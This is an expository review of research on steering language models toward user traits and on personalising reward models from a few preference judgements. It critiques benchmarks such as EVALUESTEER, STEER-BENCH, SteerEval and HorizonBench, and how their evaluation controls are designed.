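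Let $p$ be the distribution without steering and $p_k^+$ the distribution after $k$ positive statements. Let $\tilde p^+$ and $\tilde p^-$ be the distributions if every answer went fully one way or fully the other. The steerability index in the positive direction is

$$\gamma_k^+ = \frac{W(p, \tilde p^+) - W(p_k^+, \tilde p^+)}{W(\tilde p^+, \tilde p^-)}$$

Here $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The negative index measures progress towards $\tilde p^-$ in the same way. Both indices run from −1 to 1, and a value below zero means the model moved the wrong way.

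If the scores cluster tightly, $W$ is roughly the gap between averages. Suppose the two extremes lie at 0 and 1, and a model scores 0.8 on agreeableness by default. Positive steering raises it to 0.95, so the positive index is $0.2 - 0.05 = 0.15$. Negative steering lowers it to 0.3, so the negative index is $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$.

The six models reported in detail, all small and from 2024 or earlier, had strong default leanings. Before any steering, every one scored at least 0.92 on the politically liberal trait. But they also scored between 0.50 and 0.67 on the politically conservative trait, where a consistent liberal would score near 0. A model that answered yes to everything would score 0.5, so some of these scores may partly reflect a tendency to answer yes.

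More statements generally moved a model further, and more advanced models needed fewer of them. Many models were easier to steer negatively than positively, and Miehling and colleagues conclude that models have rigid internal personas. Part of this asymmetry comes from the index itself, because a model that starts near the top has little room to rise. On Llama-3-8B, 25 of the 32 baselines were above 0.5. The paper's main example of asymmetry is belief in utilitarianism, on which Llama-3.1-8B started at about 0.8. With that baseline, even a perfectly steerable model would have a positive index of about 0.2 and a negative index of about 0.8.

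Dividing each movement by the distance available would be a fairer test of resistance. In the agreeableness example, positive steering covered 75% of the available distance and negative steering covered 62.5%, which reverses the ranking by raw movement. The ceiling can't explain the exceptions in which a model moved in the opposite direction from the steering.

### Finding the relevant part of a profile

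Only a few details in a full description of a person matter for any one question. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models and LLM judges could pick out those details. Each model received a user's profile and two responses, and had to choose the response the user would prefer.

The researchers created 288 synthetic users by combining 18 sets of values, taken from real respondents to the World Values Survey, with 16 sets of style preferences. The values range from traditional to secular, and from concern with economic and physical security to concern with self-expression. The styles cover every combination of verbose or concise, hard or easy to read, confident or tentative, and warm or cold. Combining the users with 24 conversations, four style qualities and six types of response pair gives 165,888 comparisons. In four of the six types, the responses differ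 in the values they express, while in the other two they take the same stance and differ only in style.

The full profile contained about 200 statements on values and four on style. The best of the six models chose correctly just under 75% of the time with this profile and 42% without one. Accuracy was above 99% with only the relevant statements. This suggests that models can apply a preference when given only the relevant statements, but often fail to find it among 200 others.

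The 25-point gap probably overstates the problem. Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly when given just the relevant statements, so the near-perfect score is largely a result of that selection. The six models they tested also didn't include GPT-4.1. The closest was GPT-4.1-Mini, and some of the gap may come from comparing a larger model with smaller ones.

Without a profile, the models favoured secular answers, and most preferred text that was longer, colder and harder to read. These leanings had a small effect with a profile, since accuracy was only 1 to 2% higher for users with secular values. Asking GPT-4.1-Mini to reason step by step before choosing raised its accuracy more, by 5 to 6%, when the profile included values.

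When style conflicted with values and the prompt didn't say which mattered more, the models chose the response in the user's preferred style about two thirds of the time, a lead of 33 percentage points. The other response suited her values better but was written in a style she disliked. The imbalance in the profile doesn't explain this result, because the models still favored style when the researchers cut the values down to four statements.

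It is harder to say that the models were wrong. The benchmark counts the response with the right values as correct in these cases, but this is a convention, and nobody asked the survey respondents which response they preferred. Someone with strong religious views might well accept a cold tone to get an answer that respects those views. The same person might also prefer a clear answer she partly disagrees with to one she can't follow.

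The style qualities also overlap more than the design implies. Verbose responses averaged 28.2 words per sentence and concise ones 12.7. Under the Flesch–Kincaid formula, that difference alone adds about six school grades, so the "verbose" version is usually also harder to read. A model that seems to respond to a request for brevity may instead be responding to simplicity.

### Answering as a community would

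A description can also be of a group. *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) used 30 pairs of contrasting subreddits, which are topic communities on Reddit. The pairs span 19 domains and include r/Parenting with r/Childfree and r/atheism with r/Christianity. GPT-4o received 50 comments from each community in a pair, with the communities' names hidden. From these it wrote open questions with each community's typical answer, and multiple-choice questions with the option each community would choose. The benchmark has 5,552 multiple-choice items, made up of 2,776 questions, each asked once per community.

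The best of 13 models reached about 65% accuracy, while the paper reports 81% for people. Accuracy varied a lot by domain. Top models exceeded 70% on diet and religion, where communities hold clear positions, and did worse on music and technology. On abortion, Qwen2.5-32B scored 81% and Llama-3.2-3B scored 28%.

People probably do better than these models, but the 16-point gap isn't a reliable measure of how much better. The 81% for people appears to come from a Cohen's kappa of 0.815, which measures how well the pooled answers of four annotators agreed with GPT-4o's. Kappa discounts chance agreement, so it isn't an accuracy score. With two equally common options, it would correspond to agreement on about 91% of questions. The tasks also differed. The annotators chose between two options, whereas the paper's example of the models' task has at least three, and the annotators' answers counted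 only for communities they knew.

Chen and colleagues gave models each question alone or with one of four additions: 12 examples on other topics, the community's name, 12 examples on the same topic, or both the name and the same-topic examples. Nearly every model did better with same-topic examples than with the question alone or with examples on other topics. However, GPT-4o wrote the same-topic examples and the test questions together, from the same comments, so a question about screen time for toddlers could come with an example that nearly gives away the answer. The same-topic results show that a model can use what a community has just said about a topic, but not that it can extend the community's outlook to a new one.

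### What "unseen" can mean when the training data are secret

Chen and colleagues used Reddit posts from 2024 to make it less likely that the models had seen the exact text in training, but most of these communities had been arguing about the same things for years. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best when the prompt gave only the community's name. A name carries no information about a community's views beyond what its words suggest, so any gain over the question alone must come mostly from what the model already knew.

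A model can legitimately use its prior knowledge of a community, and that knowledge will help the patient if her community is large and well documented. But success with r/Christianity is poor evidence that a model could follow the norms of a hospital support group with 12 members and no website.

The other benchmarks have similar limits. Miehling and colleagues tested models released after Anthropic's statements became public, so the models may have trained on those statements. GPT-4o wrote new response pairs for EVALUESTEER, but the survey questions and the users' opening prompts came from public datasets. Because most developers don't disclose their training data, outsiders can rarely show that a model has never met a particular trait or value.

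Test designers can create an unfamiliar combination of preferences more easily than an unfamiliar preference. A person with traditional religious values who wants warm, tentative and difficult prose is probably rare in any training set, and EVALUESTEER includes such users by design. This is a milder kind of novelty, close to weighting familiar preferences in a new way. A stricter test would use invented norms that no one could predict from training text, and would first check that models can't guess them from the name or the question.

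### From a broad trait to an exact word

SteerEval, the benchmark in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (published at the ACL conference in July 2026), tests whether models can follow descriptions at three levels of specificity. The first level specifies what to express, such as autonomy. The second adds how to express it, for instance by presenting decisions as the speaker's own. The third requires an exact form, such as the word "self-authored". The benchmark has eight targets per level in each of three domains: personality, sentiment and language features.

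The researchers compared prompting with three methods that shift a model's internal activations. DiffMean adds the average difference between activations for answers that match the target and answers that don't. PCA uses the main direction in which activations vary, and RePS trains a direction on pairs of answers. Here the models wrote their own responses, and GPT-4.1-mini scored each one from 0 to 4 on the target quality, following the user's instruction, and fluency.

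The benchmark combines the three scores with a harmonic mean, which punishes one bad score heavily. Scores of 4, 4 and 1 have an ordinary average of 3 but a harmonic mean of 2. These are the combined scores, averaged over the three domains and three models (Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B):

| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact form |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
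| Prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| PCA | 1.68 | 1.49 | 0.09 |
| DiffMean | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Only the activation methods got worse as the target became more specific, and nearly all of the decline came at the most specific level. DiffMean was about as good as a plain prompt for a broad trait, but hardly better than no steering for an exact form. This is probably because a constant push on the activations can make a whole answer sound more independent, but can't easily produce one particular word at a suitable point.

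The third level is a fairly easy test of prompting because the prompt can contain the required word. The score of 2.98 shows that these models can include a phrase on request, but not that they can follow a subtle instruction such as the patient's idea of "gentle", which a program can't check by searching for a word.

Only the plain prompt tests whether a model can follow a description without examples. The prompt with examples included three pairs of answers, and the benchmark supplies 70 training pairs for each target, from which activation methods can learn a direction. Those methods were tested on new questions, but for targets they had already been trained on.

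### Choosing an answer and writing one

Only SteerEval requires models to write. In the other three benchmarks, models answer yes or no, or choose between texts that another model wrote. This is a reasonable way to test a reward model, whose job is to compare responses, but it is weaker evidence about an assistant, which has to write them. For example, the concise responses in EVALUESTEER averaged 49 words and the verbose ones 218, so a model can easily tell them apart and still write a verbose response for a user who wanted a concise one.

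Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, compared the two abilities directly. They created 100 synthetic users with 1,300 preferences, and gave each user a conversation history. They then put the same request to a model as an open question, as a question with four options, and as a yes-or-no question about one option.

One of these users finds gym routines monotonous, prefers spontaneous activity, and asks how to stay active. Three of the four options are a structured home programme, a weightlifting schedule and gym classes several nights a week. The fourth is to join community dance events whenever she feels like it, which stands out even to someone who knows nothing about her. Without any history, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 56% of the four-option questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. On the yes-or-no version it scored 55%, close to the 50% expected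 from guessing. A model that scores 60% on the four-option test may therefore have learned almost nothing about the user.

The three forms ranked the models similarly, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini had a much larger lead when the models had to write. The other models often wrote generic answers, though not always because they couldn't work out the preference. Guo and colleagues also tested preferences that a user had never expressed but that followed from others, such as wanting eco-friendly cleaning products, which someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics may also want. Models scored lower on these than on expressed preferences. But when the prompt included a reminder to consider the user's preferences, five of the seven models did better on inferred preferences than they had on expressed ones without the reminder, so they had some ability to use the information but weren't doing so unprompted.

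Claude Sonnet 4 graded the written answers on three scales, one of which gives higher scores to answers that mention the preference. An answer that suggested dancing without explaining why could score lower on that scale, although the user might like it just as much. The separate scale for whether the content fits the preference is less affected by this problem.

### When an event changes the preference

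People don't always announce that their preferences have changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulates 360 users, each with about 4,300 turns of conversation over six months. Some life events change a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event but not the change. In one case, a woman who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to want direct frameworks. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model must choose among five responses, one of which suits her old preference.

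The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly. When models were wrong, they chose the outdated preference 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options. Accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Both effects are small but consistent across models, and most errors have some other cause.

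Even 25% may be the wrong baseline. The outdated response reflects a preference that the simulated user once held, while a language model invented the other wrong options to contrast with the right one. The outdated response might sound more natural, which could lead models to choose it even without the user's history. Their choices without that history would be a better baseline.

The way Li and colleagues selected questions also affects the scores. They kept only questions that five models all got wrong without the conversation history, which removed about 91% of the candidates. This guards against the odd-one-out problem but favours questions whose correct option looks unattractive. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, so the accuracy figures are unusually harsh.

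A smaller experiment on 200 questions shows more clearly where the models fail. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon only the relevant conversations, and the models scored 27% and 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 22 and 11 percentage points. Both models were therefore better at using a stated preference than at inferring it, though GPT-6 Astra still got about half the questions wrong when the change was stated.

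Searching the history for relevant passages didn't help, because a conversation about a promotion may not mention how the user likes her answers. A keyword search retrieved the conversation containing the life event for 18.5% of questions, slightly less often than a random selection of the same size would have.

It is unclear how readily a model should infer that an event has changed someone's preferences. When three annotators read the event and the earlier preference, their majority choice matched the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases, so the implied changes are usually clear to people. But Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six related preferences before and after events they had planned. Two to five of the six preferences moved by three or more points on a seven-point scale in only 17.5% of 470 events. In the benchmark, 59% of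 questions involve a changed preference, so a model tuned to do well on it might infer changes that had not happened.

A diagnosis may change a person's preferences more than a planned event does, but it is hard to predict how. One patient who used to like long explanations will now want only the essentials, and another will want every number available. An assistant could ask the patient which she prefers, but a test with five fixed responses gives no credit for asking.

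## Can a model learn a new user's preferences from a few judgements?

A patient who can't describe her preferences can usually still pick the explanation she prefers from a pair. Several research groups have built reward models that predict a person's other choices from a handful of them, so that an assistant could select responses to suit her. Such a model can score well just by predicting what most people like, so a test has to separate this from anything the model learned about her.

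### Testing on people the model hasn't met

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, ran the standard version of the test:

1. Divide the people at random into a seen group and an unseen group.
2. Train the reward model on half of each seen person's choices and keep the other half back.
3. Give the trained model some choices from each unseen person, so that it can adapt to them.
4. Have it predict the person's remaining choices, and count the share it gets right.
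5. Score a reward model that knows nothing about individual users on the same pairs.

They repeated all this with 20 random divisions of the people.

A simpler design splits each person's choices between training and test sets, so everyone in the test also supplied training data. Like accuracy on the seen group, the result fairly estimates how well a model would serve its regular users, but it can be badly wrong about a newcomer. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, tested an earlier method called PReF on simulated users with very diverse tastes. It predicted 94.4% of seen users' choices and 81.1% of unseen users' choices. A single reward model shared by everyone got 90.3% and 90.5%, so personalisation raised accuracy by about four points for seen users and lowered it by about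 nine for unseen users.

A small gap between seen and unseen users isn't proof of success either. The shared model has almost no gap because it uses no information about individual users. A personalised method that learned nothing about anyone would also have almost no gap, so the measure to use is how much the method outperforms the shared model on unseen users.

### A person's taste as a set of weights

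With only a few choices per person, there is no hope of training a separate reward model for each one. Most methods instead use reward factorisation, which treats a person's reward as a weighted sum of components that everyone shares:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the score of response $y$ on component $k$, and $w_{u,k}$ is how much that component counts for user $u$. The components are weighted like the objectives in multi-objective training, but nobody chooses or names them. Training finds the ones that best explain the seen group's choices. For a new person, the model only has to find $K$ weights. Cai and colleagues used two components, and Lee and colleagues used eight or twelve, depending on the dataset.

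Suppose there are two components that happen to correspond to directness and warmth. Explanation A scores 2 points higher than explanation B on directness and 1 point lower on warmth. For a patient with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A leads by $0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 1 = 1.4$, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of 0.80 that she prefers it. For a patient with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, A trails by 0.4 and the probability is 0.40.

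A model can use the same arithmetic in reverse to infer a patient's weights from her choices. Suppose these are the only two kinds of patient and they are equally common. If a new patient picks A, she is twice as likely to be the first kind as the second, so the probability that she is the first kind rises from 50% to 67%. A second choice like it raises the probability to 80%, and a third to 89%. But if A had led by 1 point on both components, both kinds of patient would have picked it with a probability of 0.73, and the model would have learned nothing about which kind she is. How much the model learns from a few judgements therefore depends heavily on which pairs she saw.

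### Getting from choices to weights

Real methods have to find the weights when any combination is possible, and weights fitted from scratch to a handful of choices tend to capture chance details of those choices. Cai and colleagues' method, Meta Reward Modeling, tries to avoid this by learning a good starting point for the weights. It is a form of meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly as well as perform well.

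Training alternates between two loops. The inner loop takes one seen user, starts from the shared weights, and adjusts them slightly to fit a few of her choices. In the example, starting weights of (0.5, 0.5) give a 62% chance that she picks A. If she does, one adjustment with a step size of 0.1 changes the weights to about (0.58, 0.46) and raises the chance to 67%. The outer loop then tests the adjusted weights on the rest of her choices, and changes the starting weights and the components so that the same small adjustment would have predicted those choices better. After training on many users, a few choices should be enough to adjust the starting weights to give good predictions. The outer loop also gives extra influence to the half of users whom the model predicts worst, so that the model doesn't just fit the majority's taste.

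Lee and colleagues' method, variational reward factorisation, also keeps track of how sure it is. An encoder network turns each choice into a bell curve over a space of possible tastes, with a centre $\mu_i$ and a width $\sigma_i$. The method then combines the curves, giving narrow ones more say:

$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2} \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

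If one choice points to 0.8 on some scale with a width of 0.1, and another points to 0.2 with a width of 0.2, the combined estimate is 0.68 with a width of 0.09. Each component also has a bell curve in the same space, and it gets more weight the closer its curve is to the user's in Wasserstein distance. These steps take 0.6 milliseconds per new user once the language model has read the user's choices, while methods that fit weights by repeated adjustment take 83 to 114 milliseconds.

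In this formula, disagreement between a person's choices doesn't widen the estimate. The two choices above point in quite different directions, yet the result is narrower than either of them, and exactly as narrow as if they had agreed. The encoder can compensate only by giving individual choices wider curves. Disagreement has more effect at the next stage, because a user who lies between several components gets spread-out weights, and the method then makes its predictions less confident:

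$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

where $\sigma(\cdot)$ again turns a number into a probability, $m$ is the weighted average of A's leads on the components, and $s^2$ is their weighted variance. For the patient with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, $m$ is 1.4 and $s^2$ is 1.44, so the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.75. It falls even if the model knows her weights exactly. The formula therefore treats someone who really does care about two conflicting things as if she were hard to read.

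*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hidden weights with text. Its reward model reads a user's past choices and any stated criteria, writes a description of her for the current situation, drafts a scoring guide with weighted criteria, and scores each response against it. The description can change with the situation, so it can record that she wants brevity while driving and detail at home. During reinforcement learning, the model earns reward for scoring the preferred response higher and for reasoning that covers the user's stated preferences, as rated by a language model. The second reward is meant to help the model later infer such preferences when nobody has stated them.

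P-GenRM scores answers for a new user partly by the preferences of similar users. It groups users by their descriptions and finds the group nearest to the new user. It then adds an answer's average score under several drafts of her own guide to its average score under the preferences of several users in that group, weighting the two averages equally. If her own guides put the gentle answer 1 point ahead and the other users' preferences put the blunt one 2 points ahead, the blunt one wins. This should help someone with ordinary tastes and few recorded choices, but if her tastes are unusual, the other users' preferences could outweigh her own.

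### Where the judgements come from

Nearly all of these results rest on three datasets.

PRISM is the most realistic dataset. It has 1,500 participants and 68,371 rated responses, and *PEARL* (2026) calls it the only public dataset that combines lasting user identities, preference profiles, numerical ratings and several candidate responses. As *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) explains, participants first filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from an AI model. They then held a median of six conversations each, and at most seven, some on any topic and some about their values or a controversial subject. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The ratings within a conversation typically spanned 52 points, so people did express clear preferences.

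PRISM can show whether a method helps a varied group of real people with very little data from each. But participants wrote their own messages, so hardly any two judged the same responses. If one person preferred long answers and another short ones, the difference may come from their tastes or from their questions, since one may have asked about abortion law and the other about pasta.

Reddit TL;DR has the opposite strengths. It records people's choices between two summaries of a Reddit post, and who made each choice. Cai and colleagues kept the 40 annotators who had made at least 50 judgements, with about 3,750 pairs each. This lets the researchers test the model thoroughly on each person and choose how many examples to give it. However, the unseen group has only 20 people, and the annotators rated summaries as a job rather than choosing something for their own use.

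The users in PersonalLLM are simulated. The dataset has 9,402 prompts with eight responses each, and ten reward models have scored every response. Lee and colleagues created 2,000 users by drawing random weights on the ten scores, and each user prefers the response with the higher weighted total. The choices are perfectly consistent and the right answer is known, so this setup is a good check that a method works at all when its assumptions hold. Those assumptions hold here by construction, because each simulated user's preferences are a weighted sum of shared components.

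The unseen users also closely resemble the seen ones. In the most diverse setting, the random draw puts nearly all of a user's weight on one reward model, so there are roughly ten kinds of user. About 100 of the 1,000 seen users therefore have almost exactly the same preferences as any given unseen user. This is close to the mildest sense of "new", in which the preferences lie well within the range the model was trained on.

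### How much a few choices add

This table shows pairwise accuracy, in per cent. Each unseen user supplied about nine choices for adaptation on PersonalLLM, nine or ten in Lee and colleagues' version of PRISM, and 50 on TL;DR. The numbers after "TL;DR" show how many training pairs came from each seen user.

| Method and data | Personalised, seen | Personalised, unseen | Shared model, unseen | Margin on unseen |
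|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Reward Modeling, PRISM | 64.8 | 64.9 | 64.2 | 0.7 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, TL;DR (100) | 68.7 | 69.0 | 67.8 | 1.2 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, TL;DR (150) | 69.0 | 69.5 | 68.2 | 1.3 |
| Variational factorisation, PRISM | 62.1 | 61.6 | 60.2 | 1.4 |
| Variational factorisation, TL;DR (150) | 63.3 | 62.4 | 60.4 | 2.0 |
| Variational factorisation, PersonalLLM, most diverse | 95.6 | 95.1 | 90.5 | 4.6 |
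| Variational factorisation, PersonalLLM, least diverse | 96.8 | 96.4 | 94.6 | 1.8 |

Personalisation removed about half of the errors for simulated users in the most diverse setting, but raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2 percentage points for real people. Lee and colleagues tested each unseen PRISM participant on about nine pairs, so a 1.4-point gain is about one more correct prediction for every eight people.

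The absolute scores can't be compared across the two studies because the studies used different base models and built their pairs differently. On PRISM, the shared model in Cai and colleagues' study scores higher than the personalised one in Lee and colleagues'. The ranking of methods also differs between the studies. An older method called PAL was the weakest personalised method on PRISM in one study, almost three points below the shared model, but the best of the older methods reported in the other.

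Cai and colleagues report larger gains than those in the table because their best version, which reached 65.2% on unseen PRISM users, used features from a newer pretrained reward model. The shared model appears to have used the older features, so the table compares the two models using those. Most of the improvement on new users came from training on other people's choices. The pretrained reward model scored 59.5% on PRISM before any further training. Training it on the pooled choices of seen users added 4.7 points, and personalisation added another 0.7.

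Simple methods of personalising a model from a few choices were less accurate than not personalising it at all. When Cai and colleagues fitted each user's weights independently, without meta-learning, accuracy on unseen users fell to 63.1%, about one percentage point below their shared model. When Lee and colleagues replaced their cautious training formula with the ordinary one, accuracy fell to 58.1%, two points below the shared model in their study. Cai and colleagues also tried six other personalised methods on unseen PRISM users, and only one beat the shared model, by 0.3 points.

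The small gain from Meta Reward Modeling may not come from the new user's choices. Cai and colleagues adapted to each user in a single step with Adam, an optimiser whose first step changes every weight by about the learning rate, which was 0.001 for PRISM. If adaptation to new users worked the same way, each new user's weights would be within about 0.001 of the shared starting point. Unless the component scores are very large, a change that small could reverse only near-ties, and the gain would have to come from better training of the shared parts. However, accuracy kept rising as new users supplied more examples, which suggests that adaptation did have some effect. Scoring the starting weights without adaptation would settle the question, but none of the four variants in the paper's breakdown of the method does this.

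Lee and colleagues gave the other method one, three, five, seven or nine choices from each unseen PRISM user, and it beat the alternatives every time. Its lead over PAL was largest, at 1.9 points, with a single choice. They take this as evidence that the method infers preferences well from very little data. But one choice can't reveal much about anybody, as the example with two kinds of patient shows, so a lead that is largest after one choice more likely reflects a better guess about people in general.

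More training data from seen users barely improved predictions for new users. Going from 100 to 150 training pairs per annotator on TL;DR raised Meta Reward Modeling's margin from 1.2 to 1.3 points. Larger models didn't help much either. With a lighter form of training, increasing model size from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters raised variational factorisation's accuracy on unseen PRISM users from 60.6% to 61.2%. The remaining errors may instead come from people choosing inconsistently, which limits how accurate any predictor can be.

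Variational factorisation has a clearer advantage in calibration. Lee and colleagues grouped predictions by their stated probability and compared each group's average probability with how often its predictions were correct. On PRISM, the average gap was 0.084 for the shared model and 0.027 for theirs. On TL;DR, their model reduced the gap from 0.135 to 0.076 with 100 training pairs, but increased it slightly, from 0.116 to 0.122, with 150. An assistant could use well-calibrated probabilities to decide when to ask the patient and when to go ahead. But a developer can also improve an overconfident shared model's calibration by shrinking all the differences between its scores, and this comparison doesn't show that the personalised model is more confident for the users whose preferences it predicts better.

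Zhang, Lin and colleagues report that P-GenRM improves results on benchmarks for personalised reward models by 2.31% on average, and that drafting several scoring guides and consulting similar users adds about 3%. Neither figure measures the gain over a shared reward model. The extra 3% also combines two effects, since averaging several drafts would make scores steadier even for a familiar user, while borrowing from similar users is the part meant for new users.

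### Asking better questions

The methods above use whatever choices a person has made, but learning preferences may be difficult partly because of the form of the question. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, proved that choices between two responses can't identify the mix of preferences in a population if each person makes only a limited number of them, however many people take part. Rankings of three or more responses can identify this mix.

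For example, suppose each person compares just two of three explanations, A, B and C, and every pair splits evenly. Everyone might be indifferent and pick at random, or half the people might rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. The data would look the same in both cases. If each person ranked all three, indifferent people would produce all six possible orders, while the two groups would produce only two.

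This result concerns the make-up of a population rather than one person's next choice, but it matters here because the methods rely on the population to interpret a new user's few choices. PRISM participants rated up to four answers at once, which amounts to ranking them. Lee and colleagues kept only the highest- and lowest-rated answers from each interaction, discarding the part of the data that is most useful according to the theorem.

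A system can also choose which pairs of answers to show. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) had students compare answers written in six styles. For each question, their method picks two styles based on what it learned from earlier students and from the current student's choices so far. Each answer shown adds a penalty equal to how far it falls short of the student's best available answer. If the best answer is worth 5 points and the two shown are worth 4 and 2, the penalty is $1 + 3 = 4$. On students and topics not used in development, the method removed 44 to 48% of the excess penalty from showing random pairs. It also achieved more than half the performance of a predictor fitted to each student in hindsight. Testing on new students and new topics is stricter than testing on new students alone, and the gains look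 more useful than a one-point gain in accuracy, though the scales aren't comparable.

### Routing responses, or describing the user

A system that has estimated a user's preferences can apply them without training anything, by choosing among the answers of several existing models. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Zervas, November 2026) measured how much this helps compared with always using the single model that is best on average, so a win rate of 50% means no gain. A router that used only the prompt reached a predicted win rate of 54%. One that also used the user's preferences reached 65%, 11 points higher.

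The router with information about the user picked models with lower average benchmark scores, which makes sense if people like different things. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) also suggests that preferences differ. It ranked models separately for each user and found a correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking. For 57% of users, the correlation was near zero or negative. With Elo ratings, however, the correlation was 0.43. Users' tastes don't depend on the formula, so part of the apparent disagreement between users must come from how the rankings are calculated.

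Zervas's routers choose among finished answers, so several models have to respond to every prompt. Picking the model beforehand worked less well, because the router then has to predict what each model will write. Stating the user's preferences in the prompt of the one best model takes much less compute and performed about as well as personalised routing. Combining the two worked better still.

For the patient, this suggests that a line such as "she wants short answers, gently worded" might help as much as a choice among many models. Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues, in *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, found something similar for shopping and books. They gave GPT-5 a person's past reviews and descriptions of the items, without training it further. It predicted preferences about as well as a standard recommendation system trained on around a million interactions, and combining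 the two worked better than either alone. They attribute this to reviews mentioning qualities that many items share, whereas a click records one choice. It is uncertain whether this carries over to explanations of a diagnosis, since people have more practice at saying what they like in a book.

### Can an estimate check itself?

Zervas estimated users' preferences and used those estimates to evaluate the routing strategies, so the win rates are predicted. If the estimates are right, users would prefer the routed answers 65% of the time.

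When the same estimates of a user's preferences are used to choose answers and to score them, errors in the estimates can look like gains, as they can when researchers score a language model with the reward model used to train it. In a hypothetical case, two answers are equally good for everyone, but each user's estimated difference between them is off by one point, favouring the default model's answer for half the users and the other answer for the rest. A personalised router gives the second group the other answer, with a predicted win rate of 73%. The first group gets the default answer, which counts as a tie, so the overall predicted win rate is 62%, although the true rate is 50%. A router that sees only the prompt is less affected because it relies on an average over many people. The error therefore tends to widen the gap between the two routers, which is supposed to show the value of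 knowing the user.

Zervas's 11 points may still be real. Methods that pull uncertain estimates towards the average reduce the problem. A plain description in the prompt does equally well, which is some reassurance that the preferences reflect something real, though its score depends on the same estimates.

A better check would route with an estimate fitted to half of a person's choices and score with another fitted to the rest. In the invented case, the two estimates would disagree as often as they agreed, and the win rate would return to 50%. But two estimates of the same form both miss whatever that form can't represent. If the components measure length but not tact, both halves of the patient's choices will look like a preference for short answers, and a blunt two-line reply will score well under both estimates. The experiment with students has this limitation too, because Puech and colleagues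 calculated its costs from Bradley–Terry models fitted to the students' judgements.

The user's own held-out judgements can expose a blind spot of this kind because they don't depend on the fitted model, so the unseen-user test is stronger evidence than a predicted win rate, despite its small margins. But the test covers only responses the person has already compared, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy on such pairs doesn't directly measure the quality of the text an assistant would write. Lee and colleagues used their reward model to pick among eight new answers from GPT-5 mini, but GPT-5.1 judged the results using each user's profile. The patient hasn't rated text newly written for her, so somebody has to ask her or find a substitute for her judgement.

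## Does a good score on a user's held-out judgements show personalisation?

Suppose the patient compares 20 pairs of explanations that no model trained on, and a personalised reward model predicts 14 of her choices. The model may have learned her taste, or it may have picked the explanations that almost anyone would prefer. With only 20 pairs, the score could also be due to chance.

### The score a model gets for ignoring her

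People agree on a lot, so a reward model with no information about a user can still predict many of her choices. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested seven personalised reward models on unseen PRISM participants. The best predicted 74.3% of choices, while a model shared by everyone predicted 77.9%. On TL;DR, where the preferences were simple matters of style, the best personalised model predicted 87.0% and the shared model 73.7%.

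The shared model has to be good, though. Rezk and colleagues also tried a version that averages its reward over every token (word or piece of a word) in the response. It reached only 62.1% on PRISM, and five of the seven personalised models beat it.

Researchers can check a personalised score by changing the user profile given to the model. Removing the profile shows how much of the score comes from the responses alone. Substituting another user's profile shows whether the match between profile and person matters. Replacing it with one set of preferences fitted to all users shows whether the model has learned anything beyond what this population likes.

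The details of these controls can change the conclusion. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) had a model sort news articles into 15 categories, with six other articles from the user's profile serving as her history. The task has right answers instead of preferences, but the logic of the controls is the same.

| History given to the model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
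| The user's own | 79.4 |
| Other users' articles, matched on category and text | 78.4 |
| None, in training or testing | 77.1 |
| A similar user's | 75.8 |
| None, in testing only | 74.5 |
| A random user's | 69.2 |

Having the history raised the score by 2.3 points compared with a model trained without one. Removing the history only for the test overstates the gain, at 4.8 points, because that model had learned to depend on a history.

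The random swap is even more misleading. It lowered the score by 10.1 points, but a model given a random history scored 7.9 points below one trained without histories, so most of the drop reflects the harm done by a wrong history. Another person's articles are also usually about different topics. The category labels of the six articles alone reproduced 86% of the gap between the user's own history and a random one. When Romanova and colleagues built artificial histories from other users' articles with the same categories and similar text, the advantage of the real history fell to 0.9 points.

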